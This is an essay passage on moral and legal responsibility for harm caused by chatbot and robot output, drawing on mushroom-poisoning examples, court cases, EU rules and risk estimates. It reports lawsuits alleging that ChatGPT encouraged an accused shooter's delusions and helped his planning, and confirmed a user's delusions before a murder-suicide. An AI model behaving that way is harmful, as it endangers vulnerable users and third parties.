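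Whether the information is easy to find elsewhere matters more to risk than to blame. If the cook can find the answer in a minute, the mycologist's refusal to give it protects the guest very little, although it may spare the mycologist some blame.

### When the informant is a model

The mycologist can know what the cook intends and can be ashamed of having helped him. It is less clear whom to hold responsible when a chatbot provides the information. The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* observes that among people, the ability to give reasons has always come with the ability to answer for one's actions. Language models can produce reasons, but a reply to the post points out that they cannot make amends or suffer penalties.

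The usual answer is that the company is responsible. It decided what to train the model on and which uses to sell it for, and it can apologise, pay compensation and change the product. The company can be responsible even if no employee did wrong. Honoré distinguished responsibility for causing harm from responsibility for bearing the risk of it. An employer has the second kind for an employee's wrongs, as does an owner for a dangerous dog's bite. A company could answer for its chatbot's mistakes in the same way.

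Löhr thinks this leaves out the obligations that assertions and promises create between particular people. If a friend says that the film starts at eight and it doesn't, she owes an apology to the person she told, not to the public. Löhr argues that we cannot make sense of conversations with advanced chatbots without assuming similar obligations, and asks who has them.

Löhr imagines a future Alexa that keeps learning from its owner after Amazon sells it. If Alexa orders chocolate and socks arrive, Amazon owes the customer an apology. Amazon would also have to answer for any racist remarks Alexa made. But Löhr thinks it would be a mistake to resent Amazon if Alexa wrongly says that the sun is shining or fails to turn the oven on at six, because Amazon openly described the device as still learning and can neither predict nor control each output. Alexa cannot answer for the mistake either.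 Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap, in which somebody seems to owe the owner an apology but nobody does.

The idea builds on the "responsibility gap" that Andreas Matthias described in 2004. In one of his examples, a lift that learns from a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting, which costs him money. The lift's maker could not have foreseen that particular delay.

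Löhr concludes that we must either extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots or accept that they don't really speak, in which case we have no words for what they do. He prefers the first option. Tiehen, who denies that language models can perform speech acts, is committed to the second.

The company may still be responsible for errors even though nobody can foresee each output. A brewery cannot predict which bottle will burst, but it is responsible for knowing that some will and for using thicker glass. Löhr partly accepts this, saying that Amazon would be liable for a defective product if the errors went on for months. Allowing that much time suits his examples, in which an error spoils an afternoon or a dinner. When the question is about a death cap mushroom, the first error can kill, so "it is still learning" would be a reason not to let the assistant answer yet.

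Some philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps exist. Tigard and Köhler, whom Löhr discusses, regard many supposed gaps as accidents for which we shouldn't expect anyone to be to blame. Löhr replies that this won't work for speech, because calling an output a statement or a promise implies that someone is accountable for it. That follows only if people mean those words literally. A commenter on *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* notes that we talk about the legs of a table without expecting it to walk. *Responsibility gaps meet Wittgenstein*, a talk about language models, proposes that their output counts as speech in some of our practices but not in others, and that neither usage is more correct.

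A company could also close the gap voluntarily. *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* asks whether people could take responsibility for harm that AI causes by declaring that they do, much as they give consent. The maker of a foraging assistant might declare that it is responsible for everything the assistant says about food. The forager would then have someone to hold to account, but companies have obvious reasons not to make such a declaration.

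The company can be to blame when someone dies of liver failure if it knew about the errors or should have tested for them. Löhr may be right that nobody owes the forager the kind of apology a friend would owe, but that is a fairly small part of what goes wrong.

The murderous cook raises a different difficulty, because complicity requires knowledge and probably nobody at the company has read his messages. The company does know that a few of its millions of users mean harm, but that seems too little to make it complicit, since the publisher of a toxicology textbook knows the same about its readers. Unlike the publisher, the company can build a system that responds to what a particular user says. If it could easily detect that a user has said he plans to murder someone, and chose not to, the comparison with the publisher becomes much less convincing.

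### Reasons to keep answering

If every harmful use of information counted as the informant's act, careful people would stop sharing information. In "A Theory of Freedom of Expression" (1972), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that autonomous people must be able to weigh reasons for themselves, so the state may not silence a speaker merely because his arguments might convince somebody that a harmful act is worth doing. In his view, if the listener is convinced and acts, the listener's own judgement supersedes the speaker's contribution.

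Scanlon did not extend this principle to every kind of information. He thought the law could stop an inventor from handing out a simple recipe for nerve gas, because the inventor gives people the means to kill rather than a reason to. This distinction is hard to apply to facts about mushrooms, since the same description lets a cook find a death cap and a forager avoid one. Scanlon later abandoned the principle as too rigid.

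Autonomy also supports the forager's claim to a true answer. He may decide to take a small risk for a good dinner, but he can only decide this for himself if he knows the risk. A chatbot that exaggerates the danger to keep him safe takes some of that decision away from him, and so does one that hides it.

Refusing to answer can be blameworthy too. Honoré listed failing to warn or inform people among the grounds of responsibility. Lepora and Goodin open their book with a harder case. A doctor gave a medical talk in a war-torn country, and afterwards a soldier asked whether he should use condoms when committing rape. The doctor was certain that the soldier must not rape anyone, but answered yes because condoms would at least spare a victim infection and pregnancy, and remained unsure whether that was the right answer. By refusing to answer, the doctor might have avoided involvement in the crime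 but could have left a victim worse off.

Whether a chatbot should answer a class of questions also depends on how much the answers would help and harm people overall, which has little to do with blame. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people ask how to recognise a death cap and ten of them want to poison someone. If the answer saves the life of one honest user in 10,000, it saves about ten people. If it raises each poisoner's chance of success by one percentage point, it adds 0.1 expected deaths. Refusing everyone would then lead to about a hundred times as many deaths as it prevented. For instructions on growing a pathogen, refusing could easily save more lives than answering, because few honest users need the instructions and one success could kill thousands.

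A developer can often have a chatbot answer some requests on a topic and refuse others, which is better than answering or refusing them all. The chatbot could describe the death cap mushroom to anybody who asks but refuse to help hide it in a stew. Honest users would lose almost nothing, so the developer has good reason to do this even if a cook who used the mushroom to murder someone would be solely to blame.

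## How the law separates information from products and conduct

Someone who falls ill after following bad advice may sue whoever supplied it, and a judge must decide the case even if philosophers disagree about who was responsible. In the United States, much depends on whether the information counts as a product. An injured person normally has to prove negligence, which means that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, however, the maker of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes, no matter how careful the maker was. The First Amendment to the US Constitution also matters, because its protection of free speech can block lawsuits as well as laws.

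### A mushroom guide and an aeronautical chart

Two readers relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, Judge Joseph Sneed (1991) distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas and expression, which are not. The readers could probably have used product liability law if the ink had been toxic, but their complaint was about the book's description of mushrooms.

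Sneed's main concern was that people would be afraid to share ideas if they had to pay for every resulting injury regardless of fault. He accepted the risk that "words and ideas have wings we cannot clip". When the readers suggested limiting strict liability to books that give instructions for dangerous activities, he answered that nobody could draw such a line, because ideas often come with proposals for action.

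The readers' better argument relied on aeronautical charts, which several courts had already classified as products. One chart had failed to show the highest ground near a landing site. Like the guide, the charts described natural features for people doing something hazardous. Sneed replied that a chart is a technical tool like a compass, while the guide is like a book on how to use a compass. He added that a compass can be defective if it leads its owner over a cliff, not only if it explodes in someone's hand.

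This distinction seems to be one of degree. The chart leaves less room for interpretation than the guide, but a pilot in cloud and a forager both rely on a publication to avoid a danger they can't see, whether a mountain or a toxin.

Chatbots have features of both. Sneed suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might belong with the compass. A foraging app that wrongly labels a photographed mushroom "edible" fits that description fairly well. A chatbot's account of how mushrooms reproduce is more like a page of the guide, but the same chatbot could also identify mushrooms from photographs.

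Sneed also rejected the readers' negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check the facts in its books. Putnam had bought finished copies of this one from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited it. An AI company is in a weaker position than Putnam, because it chose the training that shaped its chatbot's answers.

Publishers and broadcasters are sometimes held liable, however. Sneed mentioned a case against *Good Housekeeping*, which had given its seal of approval to a product that turned out to be defective, and one against a radio station that had to pay after two teenagers caused a fatal crash while racing to find its travelling disc jockey and win a prize. The teenagers had chosen to speed, but the station had encouraged the race. Sneed thought a book publisher's role was nothing like this.

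Two later cases concerned false statements by chatbots. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

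In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company's warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. The journalist did find out that the answer was false, but a forager who has seen the same warning many times might not check.

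### Instructions for a crime

The mushroom guide's readers were trying to avoid poison, but the reader in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* intended to kill. In 1993, James Perry, a hired killer, murdered three people in Maryland after studying *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. The victims' relatives sued its publisher, Paladin. A trial judge ruled that the First Amendment protected the book, but in 1997 a federal appeals court disagreed and allowed the relatives to pursue their claim that Paladin had aided and abetted the murders. Paladin settled in 1999, before a trial.

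Perry's free decision to kill did not protect the publisher at that stage, although moral philosophers often treat such a decision as relieving whoever supplied the information of responsibility. But Paladin had made the unusual concession, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended criminals to use the book and that it had helped Perry. The court also stressed that the book gave detailed instructions and encouraged its readers to kill. The ruling is therefore little guide to how a court would treat a toxicology textbook, whose author wants to save lives.

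No AI company has made a concession like Paladin's. But a user may tell a chatbot what he is planning, and courts have not yet decided how much that matters if no employee reads the messages.

### When the harmful product is a conversation

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to artificial characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. His mother sued the company that runs the app, its two founders and Google, and they asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. At that stage, Judge Anne Conway had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, so her order did not establish what caused his death.

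The defendants argued that the chatbots' output was speech, which users had a constitutional right to receive. Conway allowed them to invoke their users' rights, but at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the chatbots to characters in video games, but she said they hadn't explained how the two were alike. Courts protect video games as speech because the games communicate ideas, and it wasn't clear to her that words strung together by a language model do so too.

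Conway relied on a question that Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised about social media, which was whether any human makes an expressive choice to exclude hateful posts if a platform has a language model decide which posts are hateful. This is close to the philosophers' question of whether anyone speaks when a chatbot produces a sentence. Conway did not have to answer it because she was only deciding whether the lawsuit could continue.

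Free-speech advocates criticised this part of the order. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the analysis cursory and notes that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that the ruling was wrong. Their case seems strong for a chatbot that explains a political theory, since readers can get ideas from the explanation whether or not anyone meant to convey them. But that doesn't mean the First Amendment protects every output from every suit. A commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points to the words "at this stage", which left the question open.

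On product liability, Conway separated complaints about the app's design, such as its having no age checks and no way to report problems, from complaints about what the characters said. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". She cited a Florida case in which a judge had treated Lyft's app as a product after a driver, allegedly distracted by it, hit someone.

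Her distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a ride-hailing app. Among the design complaints, she listed the characters' human mannerisms, which consist of words, such as "Uhm" and "Heh". She also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. But every sentence a chatbot produces depends on its design, so this reasoning could turn almost any complaint about content into one about design.

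Another possible test is whether the complaint would remain if the words were different. Under this test, a missing age check is a defect because the complaint would remain whatever the characters said. A false answer about a mushroom would not count as a defect, since a true answer from the same app would have harmed nobody. A tendency to agree with users falls somewhere in between, because it shows only in the words but comes from training and affects conversations on every subject.

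Conway also held that the mother had adequately alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. The fact that a chatbot produces only words counted against only one claim, for intentionally inflicting emotional distress, which Conway dismissed. In Florida, such claims typically require offensive physical contact, and all of the boy's interactions had been through electronic devices. The mother had also not been present.

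The parties settled in January 2026, before a jury heard the evidence. Lawyers describe the product ruling differently. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court found that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. Conway's wording supports a narrower reading than either, because she classified the app as a product for only some claims.

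A similar distinction arose in a later case against Meta and YouTube, which a jury found liable for harm to a child. In June 2026, a California judge refused to overturn the verdict. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the child "regardless of any of the content", according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. This is easier to show for Instagram, where other people write the posts, than for a chatbot.

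The judge also rejected a defence under Section 230, a federal law that generally stops courts from treating online services as the publishers of material that other people supply. That defence is weaker for an AI company because its own system generates the text. According to the National Law Review article, the defence is highly unlikely to succeed in the chatbot cases.

### The Florida State University suits

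The suits over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 resemble the case of the cook who wants to poison his guest. The accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial in October 2026. The family of Tiru Chabba, one of the two people killed, alleges that Ikner exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT before the shooting. Gold (2026) reported in *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit* that, according to the complaint, ChatGPT told him how to operate weapons and when the campus would be busiest, and encouraged his delusions. Cross (2026) reported in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* that a survivor, Reese Gourley, also sued.

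OpenAI denies responsibility. It told Gold that ChatGPT gave factual answers containing information widely available on the internet and did not encourage illegal or harmful activity. In September 2026, it told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Field reported that in October it denied liability for the criminal use of factual information and also argued that ChatGPT isn't a product, let alone a defective one.

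The argument about factual information is strongest when each answer is judged separately. A student who wants to hand out leaflets, for example, might also ask when the campus is busiest. But the Chabba family bases part of its case on the conversations as a whole. EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026) quotes the complaint's claim that together they would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that Ikner was planning to harm others. The family alleges that ChatGPT failed to make that connection or that OpenAI never designed it to. If that is true, the alleged defect was a failure to notice a danger, and showing that each answer was accurate and easy to find would not help OpenAI much. OpenAI could still reply that the signs seem obvious only in hindsight.

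The argument that ChatGPT isn't a product also wouldn't defeat all of the claims. In a separate group of California cases, OpenAI called ChatGPT a "software based service", according to the National Law Review article. Strict product liability generally doesn't apply to services, but service providers can still be liable for negligence, as a careless surgeon can.

Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Chabba's widow contends the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct. The families and survivors later amended their suits, and in late November 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them again (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). The suits were therefore still at a preliminary stage, and no trial had tested the allegations about what ChatGPT wrote.

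In other cases, a company might find it harder to argue that it didn't know. OpenAI's staff had flagged the account of the person who carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, but the company did not alert the authorities. Gold reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the community and that seven families sued.

One conversation can also lead to claims from both a user and his victim. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions that she was spying on him. Their estates sued separately, and in April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside hers, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. The judge said that whether ChatGPT encouraged self-harm was not necessarily the same question as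 whether it encouraged harm to others. The ruling was procedural, and he did not decide whether the chatbot was a product or whether its output was speech.

State governments have sued on grounds that depend less on those questions. In October 2026, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes these as consumer-protection suits. The claims are based partly on what OpenAI said about ChatGPT, and a company can clearly be responsible for its own advertising.

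### Talk therapy as speech

In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether treatment consisting only of talk is speech or conduct. Colorado prohibits licensed counsellors from trying to change a child's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses no drugs or physical techniques, argued that the ban violated her freedom of speech. Two lower courts had ruled that Colorado was regulating professional conduct and that any effect on speech was incidental.

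The Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Chiles's speech "does not become conduct just because the State may call it that". Colorado let her support a young client's gender transition but not help the client avoid one, so the law also favoured one viewpoint over another. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts, which must apply a much stricter test.

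Gorsuch recognised that laws regulating conduct can also restrict speech, but only in limited circumstances. One is when the words are closely connected to a crime, such as an offer to sell contraband. Another is when the restriction has nothing to do with the message, as when a ban on outdoor fires applies to someone who burns a flag in protest. Neither applied to a counsellor discussing lawful choices with a client.

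Chiles's talk therapy can be protected speech and still be an action that may harm clients. Gorsuch said that the First Amendment protects speech even when it causes great grief. He also distinguished Colorado's ban from malpractice suits, in which a patient must prove that a breach of the professional's duty caused an injury. A client can therefore still have a claim if a therapist's words injured them.

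Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that Chiles was providing medical care and that states have long regulated medical care even when it consists of speech. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* raises a related worry, since courts previously enforced professional standards by treating substandard advice as part of professional practice. Justice Elena Kagan joined the majority but wrote that a law regulating the subject of a conversation without favouring a viewpoint would raise a harder question.

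NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sees the decision as relevant to lawsuits about online speech. The decision would help an AI company challenge a law that let chatbots express only one side of a debate. But the company would first have to establish that a chatbot's output is speech, whereas nobody disputed that Chiles's words were speech. A rule against telling people that death caps are edible would also differ from Colorado's ban, because it would concern a fact that a laboratory can check. A forager's claim for damages would look more like a malpractice suit than a ban on a point of view.

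### Horseradish and software in the European Union

The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result to Sneed's without relying on freedom of speech. In 2016, the Austrian newspaper *Kronen Zeitung* recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and advised readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A woman left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. In the *Krone* judgment (2021), the Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The Court reasoned that the advice was a service, separate from the printed newspaper, and that the EU's product liability rules did not cover services. It left open whether the woman could sue under national rules on fault or contract.

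Directive 2024/2853 replaces those rules for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, and its preamble explains that this covers AI systems and software that people use over the internet. But the preamble states that information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

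A company whose chatbot gives a false answer could argue that the answer is information, like the horseradish advice. The injured user could argue that the product is the software, and that software that calls a death cap edible lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. The user's argument seems stronger to the extent that the product's purpose is to answer questions. Removing the horseradish column would not have changed the newspaper as a physical object, but a chatbot that gave no answers would have almost no use. No court has yet had to choose between these arguments under the new rules.

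Intervening choices matter less under the directive than in the American debate. If a defect and a third party's act together cause an injury, the third party's role does not reduce the company's liability to the victim, although the company may be able to recover money from the third party. A court may reduce the company's liability if the victim was also at fault. The murderous cook's choice would therefore not protect a company whose chatbot was defective. His guest's lawyers would still have to prove a defect, and a correct answer to an ordinary question might not be one.

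### Grading medical software by how people use its information

Medical device regulators already assess software whose only output is information. In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a framework that grades such software from I (lowest) to IV (highest). The grade depends on how serious the patient's condition is and on what the information contributes to a decision.

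| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Information "treats or diagnoses" if somebody will use it to act immediately or soon. It "drives" management if it guides the next steps, and it "informs" management if it only sets out options. Suppose a program never touches patients but gives doctors information to help them treat people with acute liver failure after eating wild mushrooms. The program belongs in category IV if it gives the diagnosis on which the doctors act, but in category II if it only lists possible treatments for them to consider.

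Rule 11 of the EU's regulation on medical devices is comparable. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The mushroom program could well be in class III even if it only listed options, because Rule 11 classifies such software mainly by how much harm a decision could cause. The European Commission proposed changes to the rule in December 2025, as part of a wider reform.

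In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some software that supports health professionals' decisions from regulation as a medical device. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, and it must let professionals review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't have to rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The agency generally won't enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

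The exemption treats a professional as a safeguard only if she can examine the reasoning. A program that tells a doctor to order a transplant within minutes, before she can review the reasons, would probably not qualify. Neither would one that gives patients the same recommendation, because the exemption covers only software for professionals.

General-purpose chatbots are a large gap in these systems. The systems apply to software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, which regulators judge largely from labels, instructions and advertising. A chatbot sold for writing and general questions will usually fall outside them, even if many users ask it about their symptoms. The same answer, with the same risk to the patient, can therefore come from a regulated device or an unregulated chatbot.

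### What a legal classification can show

A legal classification usually settles a practical question, such as who should pay or what a company must prove before it sells something. Legislators can change the classification without learning anything new about the world. For example, the EU decided that software would count as a product from December 2026, but that decision didn't make any program more dangerous.

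A ruling that a text isn't a product doesn't show that the text is safe. In *Winter*, Judge Sneed did not doubt that false information about mushrooms could hurt people. He rejected liability without fault for publishers because he thought it would do society more harm than good.

The legal contrast between speech and conduct also doesn't support premise 3, the claim that providing information is not an action. For Austin, warning and assuring are things people do. Gorsuch could agree and still classify talk therapy as speech, because he was asking how far the state may control it. Companies that defend their chatbots under the First Amendment rely on the text's value to readers, and text can have that value even if it has effects. Fining a dog's owner doesn't settle what the dog was thinking, and holding a developer liable for a chatbot likewise wouldn't settle whether the chatbot has intentions.

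Medical regulation provides some evidence against premise 1, that only actions make things safe or unsafe. Regulators can grade a program that only displays information, explain the grade, and require more evidence for a program that doctors will rely on in an emergency. They place these requirements on the software because its maker can correct a misleading display before any doctor sees it. This counts against a possible defense of the premise, that regulators are really grading the doctors' decisions.

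## Assessing text-only systems and embodied systems

Medical regulators grade software by how badly a patient could suffer if its information is wrong. Assessors can use the same approach to compare a chatbot with a robot, and so test the weak claim that a text-only system is less dangerous than one whose output a machine carries out.

### How errors turn into harm

Other software often filters the output of a robot's model before the controller moves anything. Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* describes an early Google design, SayCan, in which the language model could choose only from a list of simple behaviours the robot could perform, such as finding a water bottle. In another design, a conventional planning program carries out the model's plan. If the model suggests boiling potatoes by putting raw chicken in a pot and dancing around it,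 the planning program still requires a clean pot of water and leaves out the dancing.

Filters like these restrict a robot more than anything restricts a reader, who can use advice however he is able to. But like the blocks on software agents, they don't stop harmful actions that nobody thought to forbid, such as serving a poisonous mushroom that looks like an edible one.

| | Text-only system | Embodied system |
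|---|---|---|
| What carries out the output | A reader | A controller and motors |
| How soon harm can follow | Minutes to years | Often less than a second |
| What can still be undone | The answer, until the reader acts on it | The plan, until the robot moves |
| Whom one fault can reach | Anyone who asks a similar question | Anyone near a robot with that fault |
| Who notices the harm | Often nobody connected with the system | Usually someone in the room |

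*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes the potential for physical harm from robots as "direct and immediate". Speed makes a robot more dangerous to the person beside it, who has no time to react to a swinging arm. But slow harm can reach more people before anyone stops it. If a robot hits somebody, its owner will probably switch it off the same day, while a chatbot might give the same bad diet advice for months before a doctor works out why her patients are ill.

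Fixing the software can't undo a ruined liver or a broken hip, but it can prevent the next injury, and in both cases one correction can reach every copy of the model. A bad update can reach every copy too. It could make every robot in a fleet drop pans on the same morning, but only people within reach of a robot could be hurt. If the update were to a chatbot, its bad advice could reach millions of people, and some of them would pass it on.

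The two systems also leave different evidence. A chatbot's developer may have an exact record of what the model wrote but no idea what the reader did next. With a robot, people can usually see the injury, but engineers may struggle to explain why a neural network moved the arm. Jindal and colleagues cite a count of 62 million injuries in the United States in 2023, or about 170,000 a day. A hundred more caused by bad advice would go unnoticed unless somebody asked the victims where the advice came from. The first person badly scalded by a household robot would probably make the news. People may therefore overestimate the danger of robots relative to chatbots.

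### A billion answers and a thousand robots

Suppose that one chatbot answer in ten million leads to harm. Jindal and colleagues put the use of major AI models at well over a billion queries a day, so let the chatbot give a billion answers. The expected number of harmful outcomes is

1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 100 a day.

Now suppose that 1,000 household robots each work ten hours a day and cause one injury per 100,000 hours of work. The expected number of injuries is

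1,000 × 10 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1 a day,

or one every ten days. The chatbot harms a thousand times as many people as the robots. (Both rates are invented, and neither count subtracts the harm that would have happened anyway.)

The ranking is different for a single household. Someone who asks the chatbot ten questions a day gets 3,650 answers a year, with about a 0.04% chance that one leads to harm. A robot that works ten hours a day works 3,650 hours a year, with about a 3.6% chance of an injury. The robot is roughly a hundred times as dangerous as the chatbot to the people who live with it. This comparison is useful to a family deciding whether to buy a robot, but a health minister with a limited budget has more reason to look at the totals.

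"Risk per output" is of limited use because it depends on what counts as an output. If the robot does six tasks an hour, it causes one injury per 600,000 tasks, which makes a task about 17 times as risky as an answer. But if the same robot's controller sends ten movement commands a second, it causes one injury per 3.6 billion commands, which makes an answer 360 times as risky as a command. A sensible unit is something people want from the system, such as an answer, a finished task or an hour of help.

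The number of injuries also rises as fleets grow. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), the Chinese government has started an initiative to build the capacity to deploy humanoid robots on a scale of 10,000. At the invented injury rate, 10,000 robots would cause one injury a day, and a million would cause as many harmful outcomes as the chatbot.

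These figures treat a stomach ache and a death as equal, so they still leave out severity. Expected harm per day is

*H* = *n* × *s*,

where *n* is the number of harmful outcomes and *s* is their average severity, measured here in lost days of healthy life. If the chatbot's outcomes cost two days each on average and the robots' cost 50, *H* is 200 for the chatbot and 5 for the robots. Now suppose that one robot injury in five is fatal and that a death costs 15,000 days, or about 41 years. The deaths alone add 300 to the robots' total, which puts them ahead. But if one in a thousand of the chatbot's outcomes is also fatal, that adds 1,500 to the chatbot's total and reverses the ranking again.

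Both results depend mainly on how often people die, which small studies are worst at measuring. The most severe harms are rarer still. A kitchen robot could hardly kill thousands of people, but instructions for growing a pathogen might help someone do so. The uplift trials leave it uncertain how much current models would help.

The weak claim therefore holds for some comparisons but not others. A text-only system is probably safer than an embodied one for one person in one room. Whether it is safer for a whole country depends on how many people use each system and how severe the rare harms are.

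### Testing advice

Testers usually assess text-only systems by sending harmful requests and counting how many the model refuses, or by sending ordinary requests and judging whether the advice could hurt somebody.

Levy, Allaway and colleagues (2022) built an early test of the second kind, *SAFETEXT*. They collected about 17,000 posts from two Reddit forums where people post bad advice as a joke. Paid workers picked out the posts that could lead to physical harm, then judged whether a child would have the sense not to follow them. This left what Mei and colleagues call covertly unsafe advice, such as filling a humidifier with half water and half bleach. The finished set had 367 situations and 1,465 pieces of advice, some safe and some unsafe.

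Three models then each completed every situation three times, giving 1,101 answers per model. Workers judged 1.5% of GPT-2's answers to be potentially harmful, compared with 0.5% of GPT-3's and 7% of those from a version of GPT-2 with extra training in common sense. GPT-2 wrote that a hiker who sees a colourful mushroom "should probably eat it". These models are long out of date, but the example shows that researchers treated mushroom advice as a physical safety issue before ChatGPT existed.

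A test of this size can find common faults but cannot rule out rare ones. If a model gave 1,101 answers, none of them dangerous, a tester could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 3 in 1,101, or 0.27%. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one answer in ten million leads to harm would take about 30 million harmless answers, and the tester would have to find out what happened to every reader.

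She could make the task easier by estimating how often people act on dangerous advice. If one dangerous answer in a hundred hurts someone, the model can give up to one dangerous answer in 100,000, and she needs only about 300,000 answers. But then the result also depends on her estimate of how readers behave. Many testers choose unusually difficult questions instead, which uncovers more faults but doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary use.

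By the same calculation, the robots would need about 300,000 hours without an injury. The hypothetical fleet would reach that total in a month, but the company would be testing the robots on its customers.

### Standards for robots

Engineers start with a hazard analysis, before anyone is hurt. For a kitchen robot, they list its tasks and the ways each could hurt someone, then estimate how likely and severe each injury would be. They try to remove hazards through design, for example by making the arm slower and rounding its edges. They then add protection, such as a sensor that stops the arm when a person comes close, and warn users about the remaining risks.

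The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), sets requirements for inherently safe design, risk reduction and "information for use". It treats the robot as an "incomplete machine" because the danger also depends on what the robot is used for, such as whether its arm holds a sponge or a blade. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished installation, from design to disposal.

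Snover argued that only systems, not components, can be safe or unsafe. ISO seems to agree that the arm alone is not the whole system, but it still sets safety requirements for the arm. It also counts information among the things that make a robot safe, so a robot whose manual omits a necessary warning could fail the standard before it ever moves. This is hard to reconcile with premise 1 of the original argument, that only actions make things safe or unsafe.

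The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, took nearly eight years and incorporates requirements for robots that work alongside people, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 does not apply to consumer products or to service robots that the public can come into contact with, so it does not cover a home kitchen robot. Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482.

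Humanoid robots fall between the two standards, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. An ISO group of more than 120 experts from 17 countries is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to keep their balance, and hopes to publish it around May 2028. A two-legged robot may fall on someone if its power is cut, which is the obvious way to make most machines safe. A chatbot's developer can block an answer without creating that danger, although the person who needed the answer may still suffer.

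Limits on a robot's speed and force also do not ensure that its task makes sense. A robot arm too slow and soft to bruise a child could still serve her a poisonous death cap mushroom. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* therefore lists "semantic safety" separately from physical and operational safety. This is roughly the common sense to see that an ordinary instruction would be dangerous in a particular situation.

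Research on humanoids has concentrated on collisions, falls and other physical problems. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards or ethics. China's draft guideline, which Xinhua reported in August 2026, calls for at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, including some on safety governance.

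### Testing the model that plans the movements

A robot's language model usually produces a plan, and other software handles the motors. Researchers can therefore test the planning without a robot.

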